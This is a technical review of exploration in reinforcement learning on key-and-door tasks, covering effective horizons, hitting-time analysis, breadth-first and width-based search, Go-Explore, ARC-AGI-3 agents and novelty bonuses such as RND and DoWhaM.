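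Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, tested whether the idea holds when actions have uncertain results. They gave every BRIDGE task "sticky" actions, meaning that at each step the environment has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence of moves, which GORP relies on, is then of little use, and GORP solved only 26 of the 155 tasks.

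SQIRL, their replacement, also explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict the return from any state and action, so it can choose actions in states it has not encountered before. SQIRL solved 69 tasks, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. On the tasks that both SQIRL and PPO solved, their step counts correlated at 0.83, higher than the 0.48 between PPO and DQN.

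For uncertain environments they define the effective horizon as

H = k + log_A (1/Δ²)

where Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and the next best, after k − 1 steps of lookahead from random play. This is a harsh standard for tasks with sparse rewards. If random play makes the best action worth only 0.001 more than the alternative, 1/Δ² is a million. The experiments support the general explanation that PPO and DQN succeed where random play already gives a usable ranking of actions. But sticky actions add noise to a fixed grid. They do not test an agent on new arrangements of keys and doors.

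### Hitting times for chains of keys and doors

A map of every state quickly becomes too large. *On the Complexity of Exploration in Goal-Driven Navigation* (Al-Shedivat, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a much smaller description that contains only the keys, the doors and the order in which an agent can reach them.

The EscapeRooms tasks use MiniGrid's software. The agent starts in a central room connected to one, two or three others, each behind a locked door. Every door needs a key of its own colour, and one of the outer rooms contains the exit. The agent sees a 7×7 area and has 1,000 steps to reach the exit, where it earns a reward of 1. Its five actions are forward, left, right, pick up and open. Unlike BRIDGE, EscapeRooms have a new layout in every episode.

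A *dependency graph* shows which keys and doors must come before others. With two locked rooms, both keys may be in the central room, or the second key may be behind the first door. Both arrangements have the same number of objects, but in the second the agent must complete four subgoals in a fixed order before it can reach the exit.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues treat exploration as a random walk on an expanded version of this graph and calculate its hitting time. The standard way to do this is to consider the first step. If h(s) is the expected number of steps from state s to the target, then

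h(s) = 1 + Σ P(s → j) × h(j), with h(target) = 0

where P(s → j) is the probability of moving from s to j in one step, and the sum covers every state j, including s itself. Take a chain with a start, a middle and a target, where the walk moves forward with probability p and otherwise stays put. From the middle, h = 1 + (1 − p)h, so h = 1/p. From the start, the walk needs another 1/p steps to reach the middle, which makes 2/p in total.

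The equations printed in the paper do not give this answer. The system is (W − D)x = b with x = 0 at the target, where W is the matrix of transition probabilities, D is the diagonal matrix of its row totals, and b is 1 at the start, −1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. For the three-state chain, the equation for the middle state gives x = 0 there, so the equation for the start gives x = −1/p, which is impossible because a waiting time cannot be negative. Setting b to −1 at every state except the target, and dropping the target's equation, gives the correct 2/p.

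The stated settings do not match the published numbers either. The walk stays put 80% of the time, moves along the graph 19% of the time and returns to the start 1% of the time. Two forward moves would therefore take at least 2/0.19, or about 10.5, steps on average. But the published hitting time for the simplest EscapeRoom, where the agent must at least take a key and open a door, is 8.4. The table may have been calculated differently from the way the text describes. Either way, its numbers cannot safely be read as waiting times, although they can still be used to rank the tasks.

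In the table below, "exit depth" is the number of keys and doors that must come before the exit, and "width" is the number of parallel branches in the graph. The last three columns give the percentage of episodes at the end of training in which an agent reached the exit.

| Layout | Rooms | Exit depth | Width | Hitting time | With a drop action | PPO | PPO with bonuses | Hierarchical agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
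| a | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 9.0 | 74.9 |
| b | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12.1 | 25.2 | 28.2 | 6.0 | 57.0 |
| c | 3 | 4 | 1 | 15.1 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 60.8 |
| d | 4 | 2 | 2 | 13.1 | 27.5 | 22.7 | 11.0 | 48.0 |
| e | 4 | 2 | 3 | 13.9 | 26.7 | 19.1 | 4.5 | 29.9 |
| f | 4 | 4 | 2 | 29.2 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| g | 4 | 6 | 1 | 27.5 | 82.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |

Al-Shedivat and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps, with five runs per layout. Plain PPO received a reward only at the exit. A second version also received 1 point for each subgoal. It did worse on every layout except f and g, where both versions almost never succeeded, so rewards for subgoals can interfere with learning to reach the final goal.

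The hierarchical agent did best everywhere, but it had far more information than the others. In principle, one part of such an agent chooses the next subgoal and another learns how to reach it. In these experiments, the first part followed a random path through a dependency graph supplied by the experimenters and learned nothing. The second part received a reward each time it reached the chosen subgoal. The results therefore show how useful it is to know the graph and to have a reward for each stage, but they are not evidence that a hierarchical agent can discover the order of keys and doors for itself.

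Information about the subgoals was not enough without rewards for reaching them. Another version of PPO received the next correct subgoal as input at every step but got a reward only at the exit. It reached the exit in 23.2% of episodes on layout a, less than half as often as plain PPO.

Plain PPO's success rate fell with each increase in hitting time, except that layouts f and g tied at zero. The relationship was weaker for the hierarchical agent, with a rank correlation of about −0.79 between hitting time and success. However, there are only seven layouts, and exit depth alone separates PPO's results into two groups, with success rates of at least 19% on every layout with a depth of 2 and at most 0.2% on the others.

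Another possible reason for PPO's poor results is the discount factor of 0.9. At that rate, a reward 100 steps away is worth less than 0.00003 of its full value, and PPO's episodes on the simplest layout lasted 785 steps on average. This affects the hierarchical agent less because its rewards come sooner. Laidlaw and colleagues used 0.99 for their MiniGrid experiments, after finding that PPO and DQN did much worse without any discount. An algorithm's settings can therefore make a chain look harder or easier than it is.

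### Grid size, chain length, dead ends and extra actions

Empty rooms isolate the effect of grid size better than DoorKey does, because a larger DoorKey grid also gives the key and door more possible positions. In empty rooms, the steps PPO needed rose from 1,020 at 5×5 to 178,000 at 16×16, a factor of about 175, and T²A^H rose by a factor of about a thousand. In DoorKey, T²A^H rose by a factor of 160 million over the same range. A larger grid adds more difficulty when the agent has to reach the key, door and goal in order within one time limit.

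The number of states is a less useful measure of size. In BRIDGE, PPO solved a KeyCorridor grid with 108,000 states in about a million steps, but failed on a grid of four connected rooms with only 5,700 states and no locks. The shortest solution takes 17 actions in the KeyCorridor grid and 36 in the four-room grid. Because each episode is limited to 100 steps, a random agent has much less room for error on the longer route.

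The other causes of difficulty are easier to see by comparing pairs of tasks. In Unlock, the agent only has to open a locked door. UnlockPickup adds an object to collect in the next room, and BlockedUnlockPickup also puts a ball in front of the door. The three ObstructedMaze tasks follow a similar pattern. The key is in plain view in the first and inside a box in the second, and the third also puts a ball in front of the door. In the Crossing tasks, the agent passes through gaps in barriers of either walls or lava, and touching lava ends the episode.

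| Change | From | To | T²A^H | Steps for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object to collect after the door | Unlock | UnlockPickup | 38 million → 131 million | 179,000 → 600,000 |
| ball in front of the door | UnlockPickup | BlockedUnlockPickup | 131 million → 1.25 trillion | 600,000 → 1.8 million |
| key inside a box | ObstructedMaze 1Dl | ObstructedMaze 1Dlh | 61 million → 177 million | 431,000 → 732,000 |
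| ball in front of the door | ObstructedMaze 1Dlh | ObstructedMaze 1Dlhb | 177 million → 128 billion | 732,000 → not solved |
| lava instead of walls | SimpleCrossing S11N5 | LavaCrossing S11N5 | 2.5 billion → 1.2 trillion | 542,000 → not solved |
| three more actions, and a wall to pass | Empty 8×8 | SimpleCrossing S9N1 | 270,000 → 6.3 million | 15,700 → 76,500 |

In the two pairs of tasks that differ by one stage in the chain, the extra stage increases T²A^H about threefold. In two other pairs, a ball in front of the door increases it by a factor of more than 700 and more than 9,000, respectively. The agent can carry only one object at a time, so it has to pick up the ball and put it out of the way before taking the key. The shortest solution grows from 16 to 24 actions in the first of these pairs and from 15 to 21 in the second. The number of subgoals is therefore a crude measure of difficulty,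 since some subgoals are far harder to complete by accident than others.

EscapeRooms b and c show the effect of order most clearly. Both have two keys and two doors, but in c one key is behind the door that the other key opens. PPO's success rate falls from 28.2% on b to 0.2% on c. The hierarchical agent, which has access to the order, does slightly better on c than on b. Its results depend more on the number of branches. Among layouts with an exit depth of 2, its success rate drops from 74.9% with one branch to 29.9% with three, because an agent that follows a random path through the graph spends time on keys and doors that do not lead to the exit.

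Dead ends make a task much harder when the agent has to avoid many in a row, as in the combination lock, but add little difficulty when it has to get past one only once. The two larger Crossing tasks have the same number of states and the same shortest route of 21 actions, but the one with lava has a T²A^H almost 500 times as large, and neither PPO nor DQN solved it. On a smaller grid with a single barrier, lava raises T²A^H by only about a quarter and PPO's step count from 76,500 to 126,000. DoorKey has no dead ends of this kind.

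**Extra actions.** The last pair in the table gives a rough idea of how much useless actions slow learning. The empty room and the small Crossing grid have 145 and 173 states, but the agent has three actions in the first and six in the second. The three extra actions are useless because the Crossing grid has nothing to pick up, drop or open, so a random agent wastes about half its steps. PPO needed almost five times as many steps on the Crossing grid, although the wall and a slightly longer route account for part of that.

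An action that undoes progress makes a task harder than an action that does nothing. Al-Shedivat and colleagues calculated that letting the agent drop keys makes hitting times roughly two to three times as long, with the largest increases on layouts f and g. They published success rates only for agents without the drop action, so the effect of dropping keys on learning remains a prediction.

The first-step equation shows what the effect depends on. Suppose a random agent has a 0.01 chance per step of finding the key and, once it holds the key, a 0.01 chance per step of opening the door. It needs 200 steps on average. If it also drops the key with probability d per step and then has to find it again from the beginning, the average becomes

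200 + 10,000 × d

With d = 0.01, that is 300 steps. With d = 1/7, the rate for a random MiniGrid agent in open space, it is about 1,630 steps. The true figure for DoorKey should be lower because a dropped key stays within easy reach.

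## Can systematic search with a simulator solve it?

DoorKey is easy for a program that can save the state of the grid and restore it later. Most of the difficulty figures so far are for agents that explore at random and must return to the start for each episode. A program that can restore saved states can try each action once in each state, which takes thousands of steps, while random exploration may need billions.

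### Breadth-first search on DoorKey

The standard method is breadth-first search. The program keeps a queue of states to examine and a record of every state it has seen. It repeatedly takes the oldest state from the queue, tries each action on a copy of it, and adds any resulting state it has not seen before to the end of the queue. It stops when an action reaches the goal.

The program examines every state one move from the start before any state two moves away, so the first route it finds is a shortest one. In DoorKey, a shortest route also earns the highest reward. *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions* (2025) notes that the program still finds a shortest route if it checks for the goal as soon as it generates a state, which saves some work.

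Recording the states already seen keeps the search small. In the 5×5 example solved earlier, the agent starts at the top of the left strip, facing down. Only "left", "right" and "forward" change anything, so the search finds three new states. Trying all seven actions in each of those gives 21 results, but only four are new. In those four, the agent is on the middle tile holding the key, on the middle tile facing left or right, or on the top tile facing up. After two moves the search has found eight states, although there are 49 possible sequences of two actions.

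The table shows how much search is needed for the four fixed grids that Laidlaw and colleagues mapped. The agent has six actions, and the search tries each one at most once per state, so the last column is the number of states times six.

| Grid | Shortest solution | Action sequences of that length | States | Simulated steps, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 11 | 363 million | 265 | 1,590 |
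| 6×6 | 14 | 78 billion | 1,300 | 7,800 |
| 8×8 | 17 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 9,240 | 55,440 |
| 16×16 | 29 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 358,000 | 2.1 million |

On the 8×8 grid, PPO took about 15 times as many steps as the limit in the table. R-MAX's limit for the largest grid is a hundred times the one in the table, because an agent that can't restore states may need a whole 100-step episode to return to a state and test one action there.

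The comparison with PPO is not quite fair, though. Breadth-first search returns a list of moves for one layout and has to start again when the key and door change position. If training went well, a trained policy can handle a new layout without any search.

### What the search assumes

Breadth-first search needs no information about what a key is for. It treats a grid in which the agent holds the key as just another state, and only has to recognise the goal. It does need a simulator it can copy, a reliable way to recognise states, and actions with predictable results. MiniGrid can provide all three because it is an ordinary program, but a physical robot can't be returned to an earlier moment.

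Two different states can look the same in the agent's 7×7 view when the key is out of sight, so the program has to read the simulator's internal state and leave out details that don't matter, such as the step counter. If the counter were included, no state would occur twice, and the search would have to go through every action sequence.

Even a harmless counter makes the search larger. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The games' designers check each level by mapping its states and merging identical ones. In their map of one level, states appear three times because the player has three lives.

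Randomness causes a different problem because it makes a fixed list of moves unreliable. If every action had a 10% chance of failing, an 18-move plan would run as intended only 15% of the time. The program could search again from wherever the agent ended up.

The method also becomes impractical when there are too many states. Its running time grows with the number of states and transitions between them, as *Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces* (2021) explains. Each object the agent can carry multiplies the number of states by roughly the number of tiles where it can lie. On 36 tiles, three such objects have up to about 47,000 arrangements, not counting the agent's position.

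### Iterated Width and the corridor

Iterated Width (IW), which Lipovetzky and Geffner proposed in 2012, is a breadth-first search that avoids examining every state by discarding those in which nothing is new. It describes each state by a set of *features*, such as the agent's position and whether it holds the key. IW(1) keeps a state only if at least one feature has a value not yet seen in the search. IW(2) keeps it only if at least one pair of values has not occurred together before, and IW(w) applies the same test to combinations of w values.

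With n features that each have d possible values, IW(w) keeps at most (nd)^w states, no matter how many the task has, but it may discard a state needed for the solution.

Junyent, Gómez and Jonsson (2021), in *Hierarchical Width-Based Planning and Learning*, show this with a corridor. The agent starts beside a door, walks to the far end, takes a key and walks back to open the door. The two features are its position and whether it holds the key. In a corridor of four tiles, the search goes like this:

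| Move | Position | Key | IW(1) | IW(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | no | keeps | keeps |
| walk | 1 | no | keeps (position 1 is new) | keeps |
| walk | 2 | no | keeps (position 2 is new) | keeps |
| walk | 3 | no | keeps (position 3 is new) | keeps |
| take the key | 3 | yes | keeps (holding the key is new) | keeps |
| walk back | 2 | yes | discards (both values are old) | keeps (the pair is new) |
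| walk back | 1 | yes | never gets here | keeps |
| walk back | 0 | yes | never gets here | reaches the goal |

IW(1) fails on the first step back. The agent has already been at position 2 and has already held the key, so neither value is new, even though the agent has never been at position 2 with the key. IW(2) tracks position and key possession together and solves the task, which therefore has *width* 2.

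*Planning for Novelty* (Lipovetzky, 2021) formally defines width as the smallest w for which a chain of combinations, each of at most w feature values, leads from the start to the goal. Any shortest plan for one combination must become a shortest plan for the next with one more action, and any shortest plan for the last must be a shortest solution to the whole task. If the width is w, IW(w) is guaranteed to find a shortest solution.

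In the corridor, IW(2) explores as many states as breadth-first search, because the corridor has only two features and every pair of feature values is a complete state. IW(2) explores fewer states when a task has many features but only a few matter together. Such tasks are common among standard planning problems. Lipovetzky reports that IW(1) solved 37% of 37,921 problems with a single goal condition, and IW(2) solved 88%.

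The width of DoorKey depends on how the program describes the grid. If the agent's tile and direction form one feature, IW(2) can solve the task because it keeps every combination of tile and direction with the key in hand. If they are separate features, IW(2) may discard the necessary turn towards the door if earlier states already included every pair drawn from that tile, that direction and holding the key, even though no state included all three.

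### Searching at two levels

IW(2) requires a lot of computation when there are many features. An Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory, each with 256 possible values. If every byte is a feature, IW(2) may keep more than 500 million states.

Junyent and colleagues reduce the search required by dividing the features between two levels. In the corridor, the upper level tracks only the key and the lower level tracks only the position. The lower level runs IW(1) until the key's status changes. The program then starts a new lower-level search with an empty record, so every position on the way back counts as new. This method, HIW(1,1), solves the corridor with two IW(1) searches and visits the same states as IW(2).

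In larger tasks it needs less computation than IW(2), because it ignores pairs that don't include an upper-level feature. With one Atari byte on the upper level and 127 on the lower, the limit falls to about 8 million states, roughly 1/64 of IW(2)'s limit.

Someone who knows the rules can make the division by hand. *Code-Driven Planning in Grid Worlds with Large Language Models* (2025) includes a program for MiniGrid's Unlock task that uses breadth-first search to find a path to the key, picks it up, then searches again for a path to the door. Junyent and colleagues wanted their program to find the division on its own, so it looks for a feature that changed only once before IW(1) discarded a branch, as the key's status does in the corridor.

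They tested this on 36 types of planning problem, with a limit of 10,000 states per problem. The method solved at least as many problems as IW(2) in 24 of the types. One exception was Grid, in which a robot uses keys to open locked squares. It solved 3 of the 19 Grid problems and IW(2) solved 7, so the method's success in the corridor doesn't carry over to every task with keys.

Junyent and colleagues also tested hierarchical search on two mazes that the program received only as images. Reaching the door with the key earned 1 point, and touching a wall ended the episode with a penalty of 1 point. The shortest solutions took 36 and 62 steps. Their earlier planner, π-IW, which uses a learned policy to guide IW(1), scored close to zero on both mazes.

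Adding an estimate of future reward and a better tie-breaking rule to π-IW was enough to solve the smaller maze and reach an average score of 0.5 on the larger one after a million steps. Hierarchical search scored higher in the larger maze, but only when it divided the image into at least 4×4 tiles to make the upper-level features. In the smaller maze, more tiles made hierarchical search perform worse. The hierarchy therefore accounts for only part of the improvement over π-IW.

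In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the hierarchical planner averaged 5,276 points, compared with 810 for the improved single-level planner and 0 for π-IW. In *Venture*, another Atari game with sparse rewards, the hierarchical planner scored 10.7, below the improved single-level planner's 15.7. Junyent and colleagues present the scores in both games as the first above zero for a planner of this kind. However, *Deep Policies for Width-Based Planning in Pixel Domains* (Junyent, Jonsson and Gómez, 2019) had already listed a score of 240 in *Venture* for plain IW with 32 seconds of planning per move.

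The 2019 paper also shows that learning can reduce a task's width. In a similar corridor, the planner took 13 yes-or-no features from its trained neural network. With these, IW(1) solved the corridor in a single search in all five runs.

A simulator doesn't help much if the search is not systematic. The 2019 paper compared π-IW with AlphaZero on three small key-and-door mazes, and AlphaZero failed to solve the hardest one. Before training, the longest path in AlphaZero's search tree averaged 3.8 steps, compared with 7.3 for π-IW. AlphaZero favours actions it has tried less often, but it doesn't compare the features of the states they lead to.

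### Go-Explore

*Montezuma's Revenge* has far too many states for a program to list. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, dealt with this by saving a selection of states and exploring at random from each. The program repeats four steps:

1. Choose a state from an archive of those it has reached, favouring promising ones such as those it has seldom visited.
2. Return to it by restoring the saved game.
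3. Explore from there, in Atari games with up to 100 random actions.
4. Add any new kind of state to the archive, and replace an old entry if the new route to it is shorter or scores more.

To keep the archive small, the program groups similar states into *cells*. In the simplest version, two states belong to the same cell if their screens look identical after the program shrinks them to 11×8 pixels in a few shades of grey. Another version uses knowledge of the game and defines a cell by the level, the room, the agent's position and the rooms where the agent found the keys it holds. As in the corridor, the keys matter because without them the program would treat the way back from a key as already explored.

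Ecoffet and colleagues designed the method to fix two faults in agents that learn from rewards for novelty. They call the first *detachment*. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, and then wanders into the eastern one. By the time it finishes there, it may have forgotten how to reach the unexplored half of the western maze. The path there is no longer new, so the agent gets no reward for retracing it. An archive addresses this by storing places the agent has reached, so that it can return to them.

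*Derailment* happens when an agent has found a promising state but can't get back to it because it keeps taking random actions on the way. If each action has a 10% chance of being random, an agent completes a 100-step route without a random action only about once in 38,000 attempts. Go-Explore starts taking random actions only after it has returned to the state.

An experiment with a simulated robot arm provides some evidence that returning matters. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) set the arm the task of putting an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. Go-Explore found solutions for all four. An agent that used the same cells but was rewarded for visiting rare ones never succeeded, despite training for 50 times as many frames.

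In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the same paper reports a mean score of 43,791 without knowledge of the game, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier result under comparable rules. With that knowledge, the mean was 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million. Ecoffet and colleagues obtained these scores by training neural networks on the routes the search had found, because a fixed list of moves would fail in the test version of the game, which has sticky actions. A variant that used a learned policy to return to states, instead of restoring them, averaged 97,728. Restoring states therefore helps a lot, but the principle can work without it.

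### Searching new puzzles, 2025–2026

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) applies a similar idea to six preview games from ARC-AGI-3, where the player can't restore saved states. The program records each screen it sees and where each action led. It takes an untried action if the current screen has one, and otherwise follows the shortest known route to a screen that does. It hides the status bar before comparing screens, since the countdown there would make every screen look new.

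With 4,000 actions per game, the program completed 19 levels and a random agent completed 9. Some of this gain came from picking out objects to click on. Preferring untried actions on the current screen, without the routes back to earlier screens, did not help. In full eight-hour runs, the program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels.

One of the games, ls20, closely resembles DoorKey. The player must change the shape of a key until it opens the exit door. A random player wins the first level once in 355 tries, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Rudakov and colleagues' program completed two levels. The third level adds the key's colour, and from that level on there were too many states for the program to explore.

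The benchmark's 2026 scoring rules also penalise this kind of search. An agent that takes 100 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. But the rules don't count computation between actions, so an agent that can build its own copy of the game can search in that copy without lowering its score.

In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a program that predicts the result of each action, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and searches inside it with breadth-first search or a similar method. On the ten hardest public games, removing the search tools reduced the score from 72.9% to 59.2%. On one level of ls20, the agent without those tools had a program that passed all 252 checks, but it planned its route without running a search and took 233 actions, while the agent with them took 65.

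Simply avoiding repeated states helps much less. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) found that 2,331 of a language-model agent's 9,913 actions led to a state it had already visited in the same attempt. Interrupting the agent's plan at each repeat raised completed levels only from 50 to 52 out of 97, partly because the agent responded by sending its moves one at a time.

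The strongest models may not need to be told to build a simulator. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested a version of GPT-5.6 that was required to keep only a written description of each game. At its highest effort setting, it completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. It could still write and run short programs, so it may have used search anyway.

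## How far do rewards for novelty help?

Most learning agents cannot save the grid and restore it. Their designers can still borrow the main idea of systematic search, which is to favour whatever the agent has not seen yet, by adding a small reward for reaching anything new. Researchers call this an *intrinsic reward*, because the agent's own algorithm produces it. The agent then learns from

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

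where the constant β sets the size of the bonus.

The novelty bonus gives PPO and DQN a signal before the first success. An episode in which the agent picks up the key for the first time now has a higher return than one in which it spins in place.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on a count. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has reached state s during training, including the current visit, the agent earns

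β/√N(s)

Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, used β = 0.005 for MiniGrid. With that value, the first visit earns 0.005, the 100th earns 0.0005 and the 10,000th earns 0.00005. If an agent has already seen every view in DoorKey's left room about 10,000 times, its first view through the open door earns about 100 times as much as another step in that room. PPO makes the actions that led to the door more likely, so the agent gets there more often and does more of its random exploration on the far side.

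The choice of β matters because the bonus competes with the task reward. With β = 0.005 and a discount of γ = 0.99, an endless supply of new views is worth at most 0.005/(1 − 0.99) = 0.5. Walking the 18-step route to the goal is worth about 0.82, so the agent gains by finishing. With β = 0.05, the same supply of new views is worth up to 5. Reaching the goal ends the episode and cuts off the bonuses, so the agent would do better to avoid the goal. The conflict eases as the counts rise, and once the agent has seen every view 10,000 times, the bonuses with β = 0.05 add up to only 0.05.

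Exact counting needs a table entry for each state, which is impractical for images. One substitute, SimHash, turns each image into a short code and counts the codes. Kayal and colleagues used 16-digit binary codes, of which there are 65,536. Another substitute is the *pseudo-count* of Bellemare and colleagues (2016). *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) explains that this method infers a count from how much an observation's predicted probability changes after the agent sees it once more. If the change is large, the observation must have been rare.

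### Prediction errors and changes of scene

Random Network Distillation (RND), from 2018, replaces the count with a prediction error. A neural network with random weights, which never change, converts each observation into a list of numbers. A second network trains on the observations the agent meets and tries to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is the distance between the two lists:

‖fixed network's output − predicted output‖

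The second network has trained many times on familiar observations, so its error is small on those and larger on unfamiliar ones. The agent receives more reward when the error is larger.

*An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) reports that RND was the first method of its kind to score around 11,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Go-Explore has since averaged about four times as much without game-specific knowledge. RND has been less impressive on small grids. In a 2026 sweep, a tuned version solved DoorKey 5×5 but not 8×8.

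The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) also rewards prediction errors, but its network predicts the effect of the agent's next action. Both bonuses shrink as the predictions improve. *RIDE* instead rewards the size of the change between one observation and the next, measured in a representation the agent learns. This bonus does not fade during training, and the agent earns substantially more of it by interacting with objects it can control. Because the bonus keeps competing with the task reward, β needs more careful tuning.

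Several successors appeared within two years. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022) describes two of them. NovelD bases its reward on the difference between the RND errors of two consecutive observations, so the agent gets the largest reward when it moves from a familiar observation to an unfamiliar one. AGAC trains a second policy to imitate the agent and rewards the agent for acting differently from that policy.

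### Rewarding actions that rarely work

All these bonuses depend on what the agent sees. Seurin, Strub and colleagues (2021), in *Don’t Do What Doesn’t Matter*, proposed a bonus that depends on what the agent does. Their method, DoWhaM, keeps two totals for every action a. U(a) is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and E(a) is the number of times it changed the state. The value of the action is

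B(a) = (η^(1 − E(a)/U(a)) − 1) / (η − 1)

where η is a constant that controls how strongly the bonus favours rare effects. B is 0 for an action that always works and approaches 1 for an action that almost never does.

Turning left always changes the agent's direction, so it earns nothing. With η = 40, B(a) is about 0.03 for "forward" if it works 80% of the time, and about 0.96 for "toggle" if it works 1% of the time. The agent receives B(a) only when the action has an effect, and the algorithm divides it by the square root of the number of times the agent has been in the resulting state during the episode. The agent therefore earns little by walking and a lot by taking the key or unlocking the door, even without being told what keys are for.

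The "drop" action also rarely succeeds, so the agent gets a bonus for putting the key down again. Dividing the bonus by the square root of the visit count shrinks it with each repetition but never removes it. An agent that reaches the same state 100 times through the same rare action still receives about 19 times the first bonus in total.

Seurin and colleagues trained agents on KeyCorridorS4R3 for 10 million steps without any task reward to see what each bonus leads an agent to do. The DoWhaM agent took the ball from the locked room 7% of the time. Agents with a count bonus, RND or RIDE did so less than 0.6% of the time and mostly stayed in the central corridor. The RND agent tried "pickup" and "toggle" about as often as the DoWhaM agent, but seldom in front of anything it could pick up or open.

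With the task reward switched on, DoWhaM solved all eight MiniGrid tasks in the comparison, including KeyCorridorS5R3 and the full ObstructedMaze, with five independent training runs per task. It generally needed between a tenth and a half as many steps as the earlier methods, although it only matched RIDE on the largest chain of rooms without keys.

### Layouts that change every episode

Counting visits throughout training works best when the agent keeps returning to the same places. DoorKey 8×8 has a few hundred possible layouts, each with thousands of states. If the algorithm counts complete states, most counts stay close to 1 for a long time. The agent then earns nearly the same bonus wherever it goes, so the bonus doesn't guide its exploration. Catacora Ocana and colleagues point out that such an agent has little reason to explore deeply, because even its starting position looks new.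 *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) likewise describes agents that get stuck around newly generated states.

Seurin and colleagues built a maze to isolate the problem. Part of the maze has floor colours that change every episode, and the key is in a box beyond it. Agents with RND, RIDE or a count bonus stayed in the coloured part. The DoWhaM agent went straight to the boxes because its bonus depends on the action taken, and walking is the same action whatever the floor colour.

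The usual remedy is an *episodic* count, which starts from zero in each episode and so rewards the agent for exploring the current layout. Kayal and colleagues summarise two comparisons of episodic and whole-training bonuses. Wang and colleagues found that episodic bonuses matter more in MiniGrid. Henaff and colleagues found that in MiniHack, episodic bonuses do better when layouts have little in common, while whole-training bonuses do well when layouts share more structure. *Go Beyond Imagination* multiplies the two kinds of bonus. Its episodic part also counts unvisited states that a learned model predicts the agent could reach.

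Episodic counts have made some MiniGrid results look better than they should. Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues point out in *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) that RIDE, NovelD and AGAC took their counts from the simulator. The agent sees only a 7×7 area, but the simulator counts its visits to each complete state exactly. In some MiniGrid tasks, that count alone was a sufficient exploration bonus. When Ramesh and colleagues removed it, NovelD and AGAC no longer solved KeyCorridorS5R3. DoWhaM also uses an episodic state count, so the objection may apply to its results too, although Seurin and colleagues argue that a rough approximation of the count would be enough.

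An algorithm can avoid this problem by counting the agent's 7×7 views instead of complete states. These counts use only what the agent can see, and many views recur from one layout to the next.

### The walk back with the key

A novelty bonus can also fail because the agent, once it has the key, must go back through places it has already visited. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe an experiment by Roderick and colleagues (2018) in which a pseudo-count agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* discovered around 15 rooms per run with the usual six lives, but never left the first room when given only one.

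The extra lives mattered because they let the agent skip the walk back. After taking the key, it let itself die, and the game returned it to the start with the key. With one life it had to walk back, but the novelty bonus gave it no reason to. The key takes up so little of the screen that each position looked almost the same as it had on the way out, and so earned the same diminished bonus. IW(1) fails in the corridor for a similar reason.

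The problem is less severe in MiniGrid, because the observation includes the item the agent is carrying. An exact count therefore treats every view with the key as new. In the earlier example, each step back earns 0.005 at first instead of 0.00005. Methods based on similarity, such as RND and SimHash, may still treat views with and without the key as nearly the same.

### Bonuses that fade too soon

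If a bonus shrinks before the agent has completed the chain, the agent again has no signal to follow. Ramesh and colleagues show this with a corridor of blue and white tiles where the agent sees only the tile under it. The colours alternate for about 1,000 steps and then end with several blue tiles in a row. By then RND has learned both colours, so its bonus has vanished and does not return when the unexpected run of blue appears.

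Their alternative, *random-curiosity value functions*, has the agent predict further ahead. As in RND, a fixed random network turns each observation into numbers. Two predictors each learn to estimate the discounted sum of those numbers over future steps, which covers about 11 steps at the default discount of 0.6. The bonus is their average squared error multiplied by a measure of how much their predictions differ. Multiplying by this difference reduces the bonus for random outcomes, because both predictors eventually settle on the same average.

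Ramesh and colleagues compared this bonus with RND on a noisy combination lock with 100 columns and ten actions. Each correct action carries a penalty of 0.01 points, a wrong action sends the agent to a dead row for the rest of the episode, and completing the lock earns 10 points. A random agent would succeed once in 10^100 attempts. Within 20 million steps, all ten runs with the new bonus reached the last column. The RND runs reached column 46 on average and column 58 at best. A wrong action makes the agent's future easy to predict, so a bonus based on how hard the future is to predict encourages the agent to stay on the correct path.

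The advantage was smaller in MiniGrid. Random-curiosity value functions beat RND, NovelD and AGAC on KeyCorridorS4R3 over ten runs per method, without simulator counts. Every method struggled on KeyCorridorS5R3. Random-curiosity value functions solved it only when Ramesh and colleagues calculated the bonus from a view in all four directions, and RND struggled even with that view. The longer horizon was only one reason for the advantage, as giving the predictor a memory and including the disagreement term each helped too.

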